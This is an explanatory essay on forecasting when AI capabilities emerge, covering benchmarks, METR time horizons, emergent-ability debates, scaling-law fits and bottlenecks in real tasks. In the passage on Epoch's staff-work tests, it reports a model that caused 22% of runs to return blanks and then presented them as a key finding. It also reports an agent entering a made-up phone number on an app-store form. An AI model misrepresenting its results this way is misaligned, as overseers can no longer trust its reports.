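# Forecasting when AI capabilities emerge, and how combined bottlenecks limit their use and misuse

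## What makes the timing and the effects of new AI abilities hard to forecast?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often combine several predictions. Someone who says that "AI will write our software by 2028" may mean that a model will pass programming tests, that it will deliver finished programs people can use, or that companies will employ fewer programmers. These claims require different evidence, and a forecaster can get one right and miss the others by years. Forecasts of harm also combine separate predictions about whether an AI system will gain an ability, whether that ability will be enough to complete a real task, and whether someone will use it to hurt people.

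Publishing a phone app is a modest task with many steps, from writing the program to dealing with the store's reviewers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave nearly all of this work to an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, posted its privacy policy online, completed the store's forms and submitted the app to Apple, which took ten days to make a decision.

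The project succeeded in getting a working app into the store, but the agent could not have done it without people, who stepped in five times. Four of those interventions had little to do with the agent's skill. For instance, Apple's system blocks software from clicking through its two-factor login prompts, and the program that ran the agent crashed once. The fifth was the agent's own failure. While monitoring the review, it could not find login credentials that the researchers had already supplied, though it recovered after asking for help. There were also smaller flaws: the agent entered a made-up phone number on one form, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to argue with a reviewer over a rejection, which might have been the hardest step.

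### A score, a finished task and an event

Three quantities in this story are easy to confuse. The first is the date when some model reaches a given score on a programming test. The second is the date when an agent can take an app from idea to app store without help. The third is a rate, the number of agent-made apps that people submit in a year.

An AI ability can be nearly in place before its expected effects appear. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing their result, because the setup took only about eight hours of human work and could be reused for every later submission, which makes spam easy to produce. They also note that Apple's reviews seem to have slowed, possibly because of coding agents, but the number of apps published remains well below its 2016 peak.

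Forecasts of when new AI abilities will appear rest mostly on benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, on which researchers compare models. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, often using a scaling law, which is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size or to the amount of computation or data used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a tenfold increase in training computation tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this pattern has held while models grew a millionfold. But the pattern is only an observed regularity and may not hold beyond the range people have tried. It also describes technical measures of performance, not how useful a model is. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

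Smooth curves can also hide jumps in particular abilities. An emergent capability is an ability that is near chance level in weaker models and appears, seemingly abruptly, in stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, since the improvement came from a change in prompting and not from a bigger model. This may make forecasting even harder, because the average error can fall on schedule while the date of a particular skill depends on a technique nobody has tried yet. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

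Much of the recent debate uses a different measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The doubling time is how long the best measured horizon takes to double. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and records their times. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

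A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a human two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and their success rate varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike much ordinary work, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most of them also involve software, so the fair human comparison is a freelancer new to the project rather than an employee who has been there for years.

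The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This matters little for forecasting when a model will reach a stated score, but it matters when the score is used as a proxy for something else, such as how near AI is to doing a job.

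The best evidence for when AI will be able to complete a task comes from giving models real work. Benchmarks can overstate or understate what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if researchers can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark, developers can train for it, so high scores may not carry over to messier work. But a capable agent may also fail a test because it hits a CAPTCHA or a badly built web page, and nobody can afford to spend a thousand dollars per attempt across hundreds of tasks.

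Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output against the standards they apply to employees, and the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. They concluded that "a 65% score is still a failed task", since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. In a pilot experiment, one model set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models under study. Anyone using such work still has to find the mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, and none met the employee standard.

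METR has extended its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as fast-improving and harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models seem weaker at judgment, where nobody can check success automatically, than at coding or mathematics. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that one of the newest models was often at expert level on computer work but still well behind people in places. Mollick adds that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

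The third quantity, the yearly rate of some event, needs a different kind of evidence. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. If a type of accident has happened three times in sixty years, its base rate is one in twenty per year. That is a sensible prior for next year until something, possibly a new AI model, gives a reason to change it.

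The effect of a new AI ability depends partly on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. A model that explains only what any textbook explains equally well gives little uplift, however well it scores on tests. Users' impressions are also a poor guide to uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. Today's tools are far better than those in the study, but that is no reason to trust self-reports more.

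Even when AI makes an act much easier, how often it happens still depends on whether people want to do it, attempt it and overcome the remaining obstacles. Incident counts are the most direct evidence of this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to new Epoch data on whether advancing cyber capabilities are affecting people's lives. Epoch describes the data as showing flat incidents since Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Incidents could stay flat even if models are able to help attackers, so a record benchmark score does not show that attacks are rising.

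### Failures multiply and delays add

The three quantities are separated largely by the number of steps between them. A bottleneck is a step whose speed, capacity or success rate limits the whole task, and steps can do this in two basic ways.

One is through failure. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at any other. If every step must succeed, the chance of finishing is

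$$p^n.$$

An agent with a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right has about a 60% chance of completing the whole task by this formula. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the barriers to automating most intellectual work that small errors over many sequential steps compound into larger failures. The formula leaves out a lot, most obviously the chance to notice a mistake and try again, as the agent with the lost credentials did after asking for help.

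The other way is through delay. When steps must happen one after another, their durations add up, and making one step faster saves at most the time that step took. The app needed 45 minutes of work from the agent and ten days from Apple, so an agent ten times as fast would have cut the total by about 40 minutes. Kapoor and colleagues attribute $25 of the roughly $1,000 in running costs to building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had answered.

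According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and doctor training, whereas coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release. Combined rate limits (not a standard term) are the joint effect of several steps that each restrict how fast, how often or how reliably a whole task gets done. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system faces several of these limits at once, and a better model removes only some of them.

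AI abilities have repeatedly arrived before informed people expected them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded in March that software forecasts from that January already looked much too conservative. Such misses are a reason to expect surprises soon, but bottlenecks are a reason to expect the effects late. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times what OpenAI measures on its internal work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two pitfalls for policymakers, which are underestimating abilities that emerge fast and overreacting to technical advances that may never become practical uses.

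Both expectations can be right about the same system, since the first is mostly about scores and the second is mostly about finished tasks and events. But bottlenecks can ease suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their evaluation because a model could now produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Before then, a better model had meant a better draft for a human to fix. A harder task could likewise stay infeasible for years while scores climb, then become feasible soon after its last weak step improves. A long period without successes is therefore weaker evidence about the next year than it seems, and how much weaker depends on which steps are still hard and how many people are trying.

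## Why do some abilities appear suddenly, and can the moment be predicted?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about why emergent capabilities seem to appear abruptly. The cause matters because forecasters can use early signs in weaker models to predict roughly when some jumps will come, but other jumps may have no such signs.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden improvement. One was on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero even as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) scored much higher. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. Another example was on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions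 in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a differently built model of similar size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without any of the major design changes they had suggested.

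### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed an explanation in which nothing sudden happens inside the model. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that its error per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following a scaling law with constants $c$ and $\alpha$:

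$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

The chance of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also improves smoothly. But if the answer has $n$ tokens and the test gives credit only when every one is right, the score is roughly $p^n$, as for any task whose steps must all succeed. For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
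|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest in the left-hand column, but it adds only 11 percentage points in the right-hand column, while the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 200 questions, the model in the table's first row would usually get none right, so a researcher would record a success rate of zero when the true rate is one in a thousand.

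Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but scored each one by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct it. With this scoring, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring.

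They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had marked apparent jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the option the model rates most probable is correct. When they rescored LaMDA's answers using the probabilities it gave to each option, its jumps disappeared. They also produced an apparent jump in some small image-reconstruction networks by counting only images with an error below a cut-off, even though the networks' error fell smoothly with size.

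Schaeffer told Stanford's HAI institute that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim, that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answer rose with size while their scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise sharply.

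Some of the criticism concerns the new scoring rules. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. By their count, a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the graph in which more test data seems to remove the jump uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

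A more basic objection is that the real task may be all-or-nothing. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only most of its digits right. If ten steps must all be right, a model with 80% accuracy per step gives a usable answer about one time in nine, and a model with 99% does so nine times in ten. The user sees an abrupt change even though the model improved gradually. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that in many settings that matter for policy, the measure people care about most may be discontinuous in this way.

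So the scoring argument bears mainly on whether people can predict a jump, and much less on whether the jump is important. A forecaster who measures single steps can see progress from 0.5 to 0.8 while the whole-answer score is still low. Predicting when the jump will happen is harder. If the forecaster expects 0.95 per step and the next model reaches only 0.90, the whole-answer score will be 35% instead of the predicted 60%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Finally, the forecaster has to know what the steps are and how to grade them, which is easy for addition but not for most other tasks.

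### Thresholds, combinations and luck

Some abilities still appear suddenly when the scoring method is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A model's pretraining loss is its average error in these predictions. Loss is a better measure than size because a small model trained on enough good text can outperform a large one. For example, LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation.

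Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On eight sets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics problems in both languages, models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the right option. Snell and colleagues also found jumps under this kind of scoring, on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

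In these results, scores began to rise once loss fell below 2.2, but the rise was gradual, so a model that has just passed the threshold is only slightly better than guessing. Forecasting when an ability becomes useful therefore requires predicting how fast scores will rise after the threshold, as well as when a model will reach it.

Such thresholds may arise because models have limited capacity. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share it began to learn them, and the critical share was lower for larger models. Gu and colleagues argue that training uses a model's capacity where it reduces the average error most, so none goes to a specialised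 subject until learning that subject would reduce the error more than learning other text.

Another possible reason is that a small model can't carry out the computation. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that no model can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the view that scoring explains every jump, but the problem is artificial and doesn't show how many real abilities are like it.

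Jumps can also happen when an ability combines several skills. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, then asked for combinations they had left out of the training data. The models gained control of shape, colour and size at different times, but the ability to produce the missing combinations appeared suddenly, because it depended on the product of their accuracies on all three. If a model gets each property right 50% of the time, about one picture in eight is correct. At 90%, nearly three in four are. All-or-nothing scoring involves the same arithmetic, but here the task itself requires every property to be right. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying the results of their small synthetic experiment directly to large models.

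Large models may learn to combine skills quickly. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue mathematically from the scaling laws that models become competent at combinations of skills at a similar rate to the individual skills. If so, a new model might have many combined abilities that nobody has thought to test.

An average score can also stay flat because scores on easy and hard questions are moving in opposite directions. In work that Berti and colleagues describe, Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled out, and the overall score rose sharply once both were rising. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions and predicted the sharp rise better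 than a standard S-shaped curve did, although they worked mainly with multiple-choice tests.

Luck is the explanation that troubles forecasters most. A starting value called the seed determines the random numbers from which training begins and the random order of the training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much the seed matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on a form of addition, using numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly with size, but a graph with only one run per size could show a sudden breakthrough or a steady climb, depending on the seeds used.

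The researchers found something similar with real language models. They made 80 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced part of each with new random numbers, and trained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on MMLU because they still lacked one small skill, replying with a valid multiple-choice option. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, those that had learned to do this and those that hadn't. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A version of the model three times as large already did so consistently at 10%. The split was still visible when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers.

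*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to when abilities appear during training. The same ability appeared at different points depending on the random starting numbers, and larger models gained it earlier and more often. On this account, scale changes the odds, so forecasters can give only a probability for a single run near the threshold, and a company that trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

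If luck explains some of the sudden jumps, averages over many models should look smooth. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. This suggests that the most dramatic examples come partly from the habit of comparing a few famous models, but it doesn't test the role of luck directly, because the models also differed in design and training data.

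No single explanation covers all the cases. All-or-nothing scoring explains the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic well, but it can't explain why scores on the exam questions stay flat even when the scoring gives credit for probabilities. If forecasters don't know which explanation applies to an ability that no model has shown yet, they also don't know whether a smoother measure would show signs of it in advance.

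### Fitting scores to the training loss

The most common prediction method has two stages. Researchers first train a series of small models and fit a scaling law that relates computation to loss. They then fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on some task. To predict the score of a large model, they read its expected loss off the first curve and put it into the second. A typical form for the second curve is

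$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ measures the model's error on text held back from training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models.

This can work well. In a version by Chen and colleagues, described in the survey by Berti and colleagues, predictions were off by about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. Scores that look like zero make the second curve hard to fit, but more careful measurement sometimes helps. Hu and colleagues, also covered in the survey, had a model try each question a great many times, so that they could detect even a tiny success rate and include it in the fit. They tested this only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

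Broader tests are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit the usual curve. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The trend could also depend on choices that look harmless. When Lourie and colleagues measured the models' error on a different collection of text, the training data that had looked better for one task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three behaved differently between the groups. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's. These comparisons draw on only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues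 allow that better techniques may make prediction more reliable. But a forecaster can't assume that a curve that held for one task will hold for another.

More recent papers haven't overturned this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says task scores are still hard to predict reliably, even with carefully chosen measures and more flexible curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to a more hopeful result, that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, design and training settings, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

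That condition is hard to meet because developers often change their data to improve the next model. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who gave a mainly English model further training in Basque. They trained one copy only on Basque and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two copies became equally good at predicting Basque text, but the second copy's score on multiple-choice questions jumped by eight percentage points within 2,000 training steps, while the first copy's score never made a similar jump. The Basque-only copy had become much worse at learning from examples in a prompt, which its loss on Basque text did not show.

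Forecasters cannot fit the second curve if every model so far has scored at chance, because those scores are equally consistent with a rise that starts in the next model, a rise that starts ten models later, and no rise.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to get around this with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed earlier than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and it succeeds earlier still with more fine-tuning examples. They planned to measure this shift in weak models and work backwards to estimate when a model given almost no examples would start to succeed.

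They began with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, so that one training run supplied models with many different levels of loss. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and tested it. For each amount, they described the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score at chance, $A$ is the steepness of the climb, and $E$ is the loss at which the climb begins, the point of emergence. They found that $E$ moves in a regular way with the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$. Their "emergence law" is

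$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

with $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ fitted to all the results at once. To predict when an ordinary model will emerge, they set $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt and read off $E$.

They tried the method on four tasks: MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). They fitted the law on checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, which were at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was close to the real one on all four tasks. They then removed the better checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU, it still worked when the first successful model needed 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.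 The GSM8K figure slightly overstates how early the prediction works, because one attempt made closer to the jump narrowly failed.

These forecasts give only a short warning. If a developer's training runs use four times as much computation each year, a forecast gives about a year's notice on the best of these tasks, where it reaches four times ahead, and roughly six months on the worst. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with the work on GPT-4, in which OpenAI predicted some scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Those scores measured abilities that smaller models already had to some degree, and OpenAI acknowledged in its report that other abilities remained hard to predict.

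Snell and colleagues also had an advantage that a real forecaster wouldn't, because they chose tasks on which larger models had already succeeded. Their test showed that the method can predict when a jump will happen if one does, but they did not measure how often it would predict a jump that never comes. They made one real forecast, on a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Using the emergence law, they predicted a jump at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check this against.

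It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the jump. It may speed up a change that training would have brought anyway, or bring out something the model can already do. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will work less well for agents, whose abilities matter most for long tasks. Agents have to combine many skills, and a few hundred examples of a single task may not be enough.

### Watching for a precursor inside the model

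Researchers can sometimes see an ability forming before any test detects it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, a simple ability that helps language models continue patterns. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, induction lets the model predict that "Okafor" comes next. Earlier research had shown that models build this ability in two parts. One component learns to look back at the previous token, and a second component then uses the result to find and copy what followed last time. The first component is a precursor whose strength researchers can measure directly.

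Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that were identical except for their seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The moment when the precursor passed a fixed strength almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would gain induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a method can forecast, unless the method also gives a lead time. The same caution applies to a monitor that Li and colleagues built for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Berti and colleagues. The monitor follows the routes that text takes through the model's components, and its correlation with test scores is above 0.97. It can therefore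 substitute for testing with little effort, but it may not give early warning.

Howe also tested the precursor rule on models that could never gain induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training text had no repetition to learn from. The rule gave no false alarms. It then passed two blind tests, in which Howe fixed the prediction before training new models on a changed set-up. The predicted interval contained the moment when induction appeared for 10 out of 10 models in one test and 9 out of 10 in the other.

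Howe then found two cases where the rule failed. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token is useful for its own sake, the precursor appeared in all ten models that could never gain induction. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. The rule also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The gap between precursor and ability more than doubled, so a fixed warning of 975 steps was no longer right. Induction instead arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm came. This proportional rule fitted all 80 runs with a valid signal, and it held for all five models in a third blind test.

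This is the most careful of the forecasts because it includes intervals, lead times and false-alarm rates, but it covers only one well-understood ability in very small models. There is some evidence that the approach could extend further. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that several abilities appeared when a model learned a particular pattern of attention to earlier tokens. Copying that pattern into an earlier checkpoint could produce the ability, which suggests that the pattern is a real bottleneck rather than a coincidence. But researchers identified these patterns only after the abilities had appeared. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have a single training run and no comparison models in which the ability is blocked.

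### How far ahead these methods reach

All of these methods require a named ability and a test that can detect it. That's easy for addition or induction. But before anyone can forecast an ability that might help someone do harm, experts have to think of it, define it and build the test. Wei and colleagues observed that developers don't explicitly train for many of the tasks that models turn out to be able to do, and that the full range of these tasks is probably unknown. None of the methods can warn about an ability that no one has thought to test for.

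Each method also needs something that exists only when the jump is fairly close. Fitting scores to loss requires models that already succeed occasionally. An emergence law requires a set of examples for fine-tuning and models strong enough that fine-tuning raises their scores above chance. A precursor can be seen only once the training run is under way, and the warning lasts for a fraction of that run. Such a warning might give a developer time to prepare safeguards before release, but it would be of little use to a government planning new laws.

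Forecasters can't extend the range by combining short forecasts. To look a further fourfold ahead, Snell and colleagues would need checkpoints from a model that nobody has trained yet. By the time it exists, its developer may have changed the data or the design, and the old curves may no longer apply. Forecasts several years ahead therefore have to rely on broader trends, such as the growth of time horizons, which can continue smoothly without showing which abilities will arrive.

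## Why do forecasts made years ahead miss?

The simplest long-range forecast takes the growth of time horizons so far and assumes that it will continue. The curve that METR fits for each AI agent has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, $\alpha$ rises with the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how sharply its chances fall each time the task length doubles. When $p$ is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. METR then plots each horizon against the model's release date. As Nguyen and Fithian point out in their reanalysis, the release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the exponential growth on the plot is an observation and not something the method builds in.

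If horizons double every $D$ months, the time it takes to get from a horizon of $h$ to a longer one, $H$, is

$$D \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. The forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR has published several estimates of how long the time horizon of AI models takes to double. In March 2025, it estimated about seven months. In January 2026, it retested many of the models on a larger set of tasks and got 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. By November 2026, the estimate from Kinniment and colleagues was about 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a convenient starting point because its horizon was about an hour.

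| Doubling time | Growth in one year | From one hour to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 52 months | June 2029 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 32 months | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 27 months | May 2027 |

The first and last rows differ by two years, although both come from the same organisation using the same basic method.

The falling estimates partly reflect AI speeding up, but they also cover different periods and use different tasks. The seven-month figure is for 2019 to 2025. On METR's old tasks, models released since 2023 already had a doubling time of 165 days. So about half of the drop from 196 days to 131 came from leaving out the early years, and the other half came from changing the tasks. When METR combined the new results with its old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time for the whole period was still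 196 days.

The new tests changed the slope because they lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, though the models themselves had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks.

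Even one set of tasks can give a wide range of forecasts. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts month-long tasks between 26 and 39 months after one-hour tasks. Measuring from 2024 instead gives a doubling time of 89 days and a wait of less than 22 months. That doubling time is shorter than the November 2026 figure, but the tasks had changed again by then, so the comparison doesn't show that progress slowed.

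An error in the growth rate distorts a long-range forecast much more than an error in the starting level. If a model's true horizon is half the measured one, each forecast milestone arrives only one doubling time later. But if two forecasters start from the same horizon and assume doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two years and more than 270 after five.

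The original trend has already had one such test. In a note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of about 2.4. The author still thinks the paper did well, because it aimed to estimate the long-run slope and a rough date for month-long tasks, which it put at 2030. That is a fair defence of the paper as a summary of the past, but anyone who used the slope to plan for the following year would have expected much slower growth than occurred.

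Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar surprise even after allowing for faster growth. On 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

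It is unclear how much of that revision the new measurement justified. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with anything from almost no progress since the previous model to nearly four doublings. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours.

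### Hard tasks and human times

Wide intervals like these arise when models can complete most of the tasks in a test. To estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. If there are only a few, that length lies near or beyond the edge of the data, and one or two unusual tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. According to the note on limits, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

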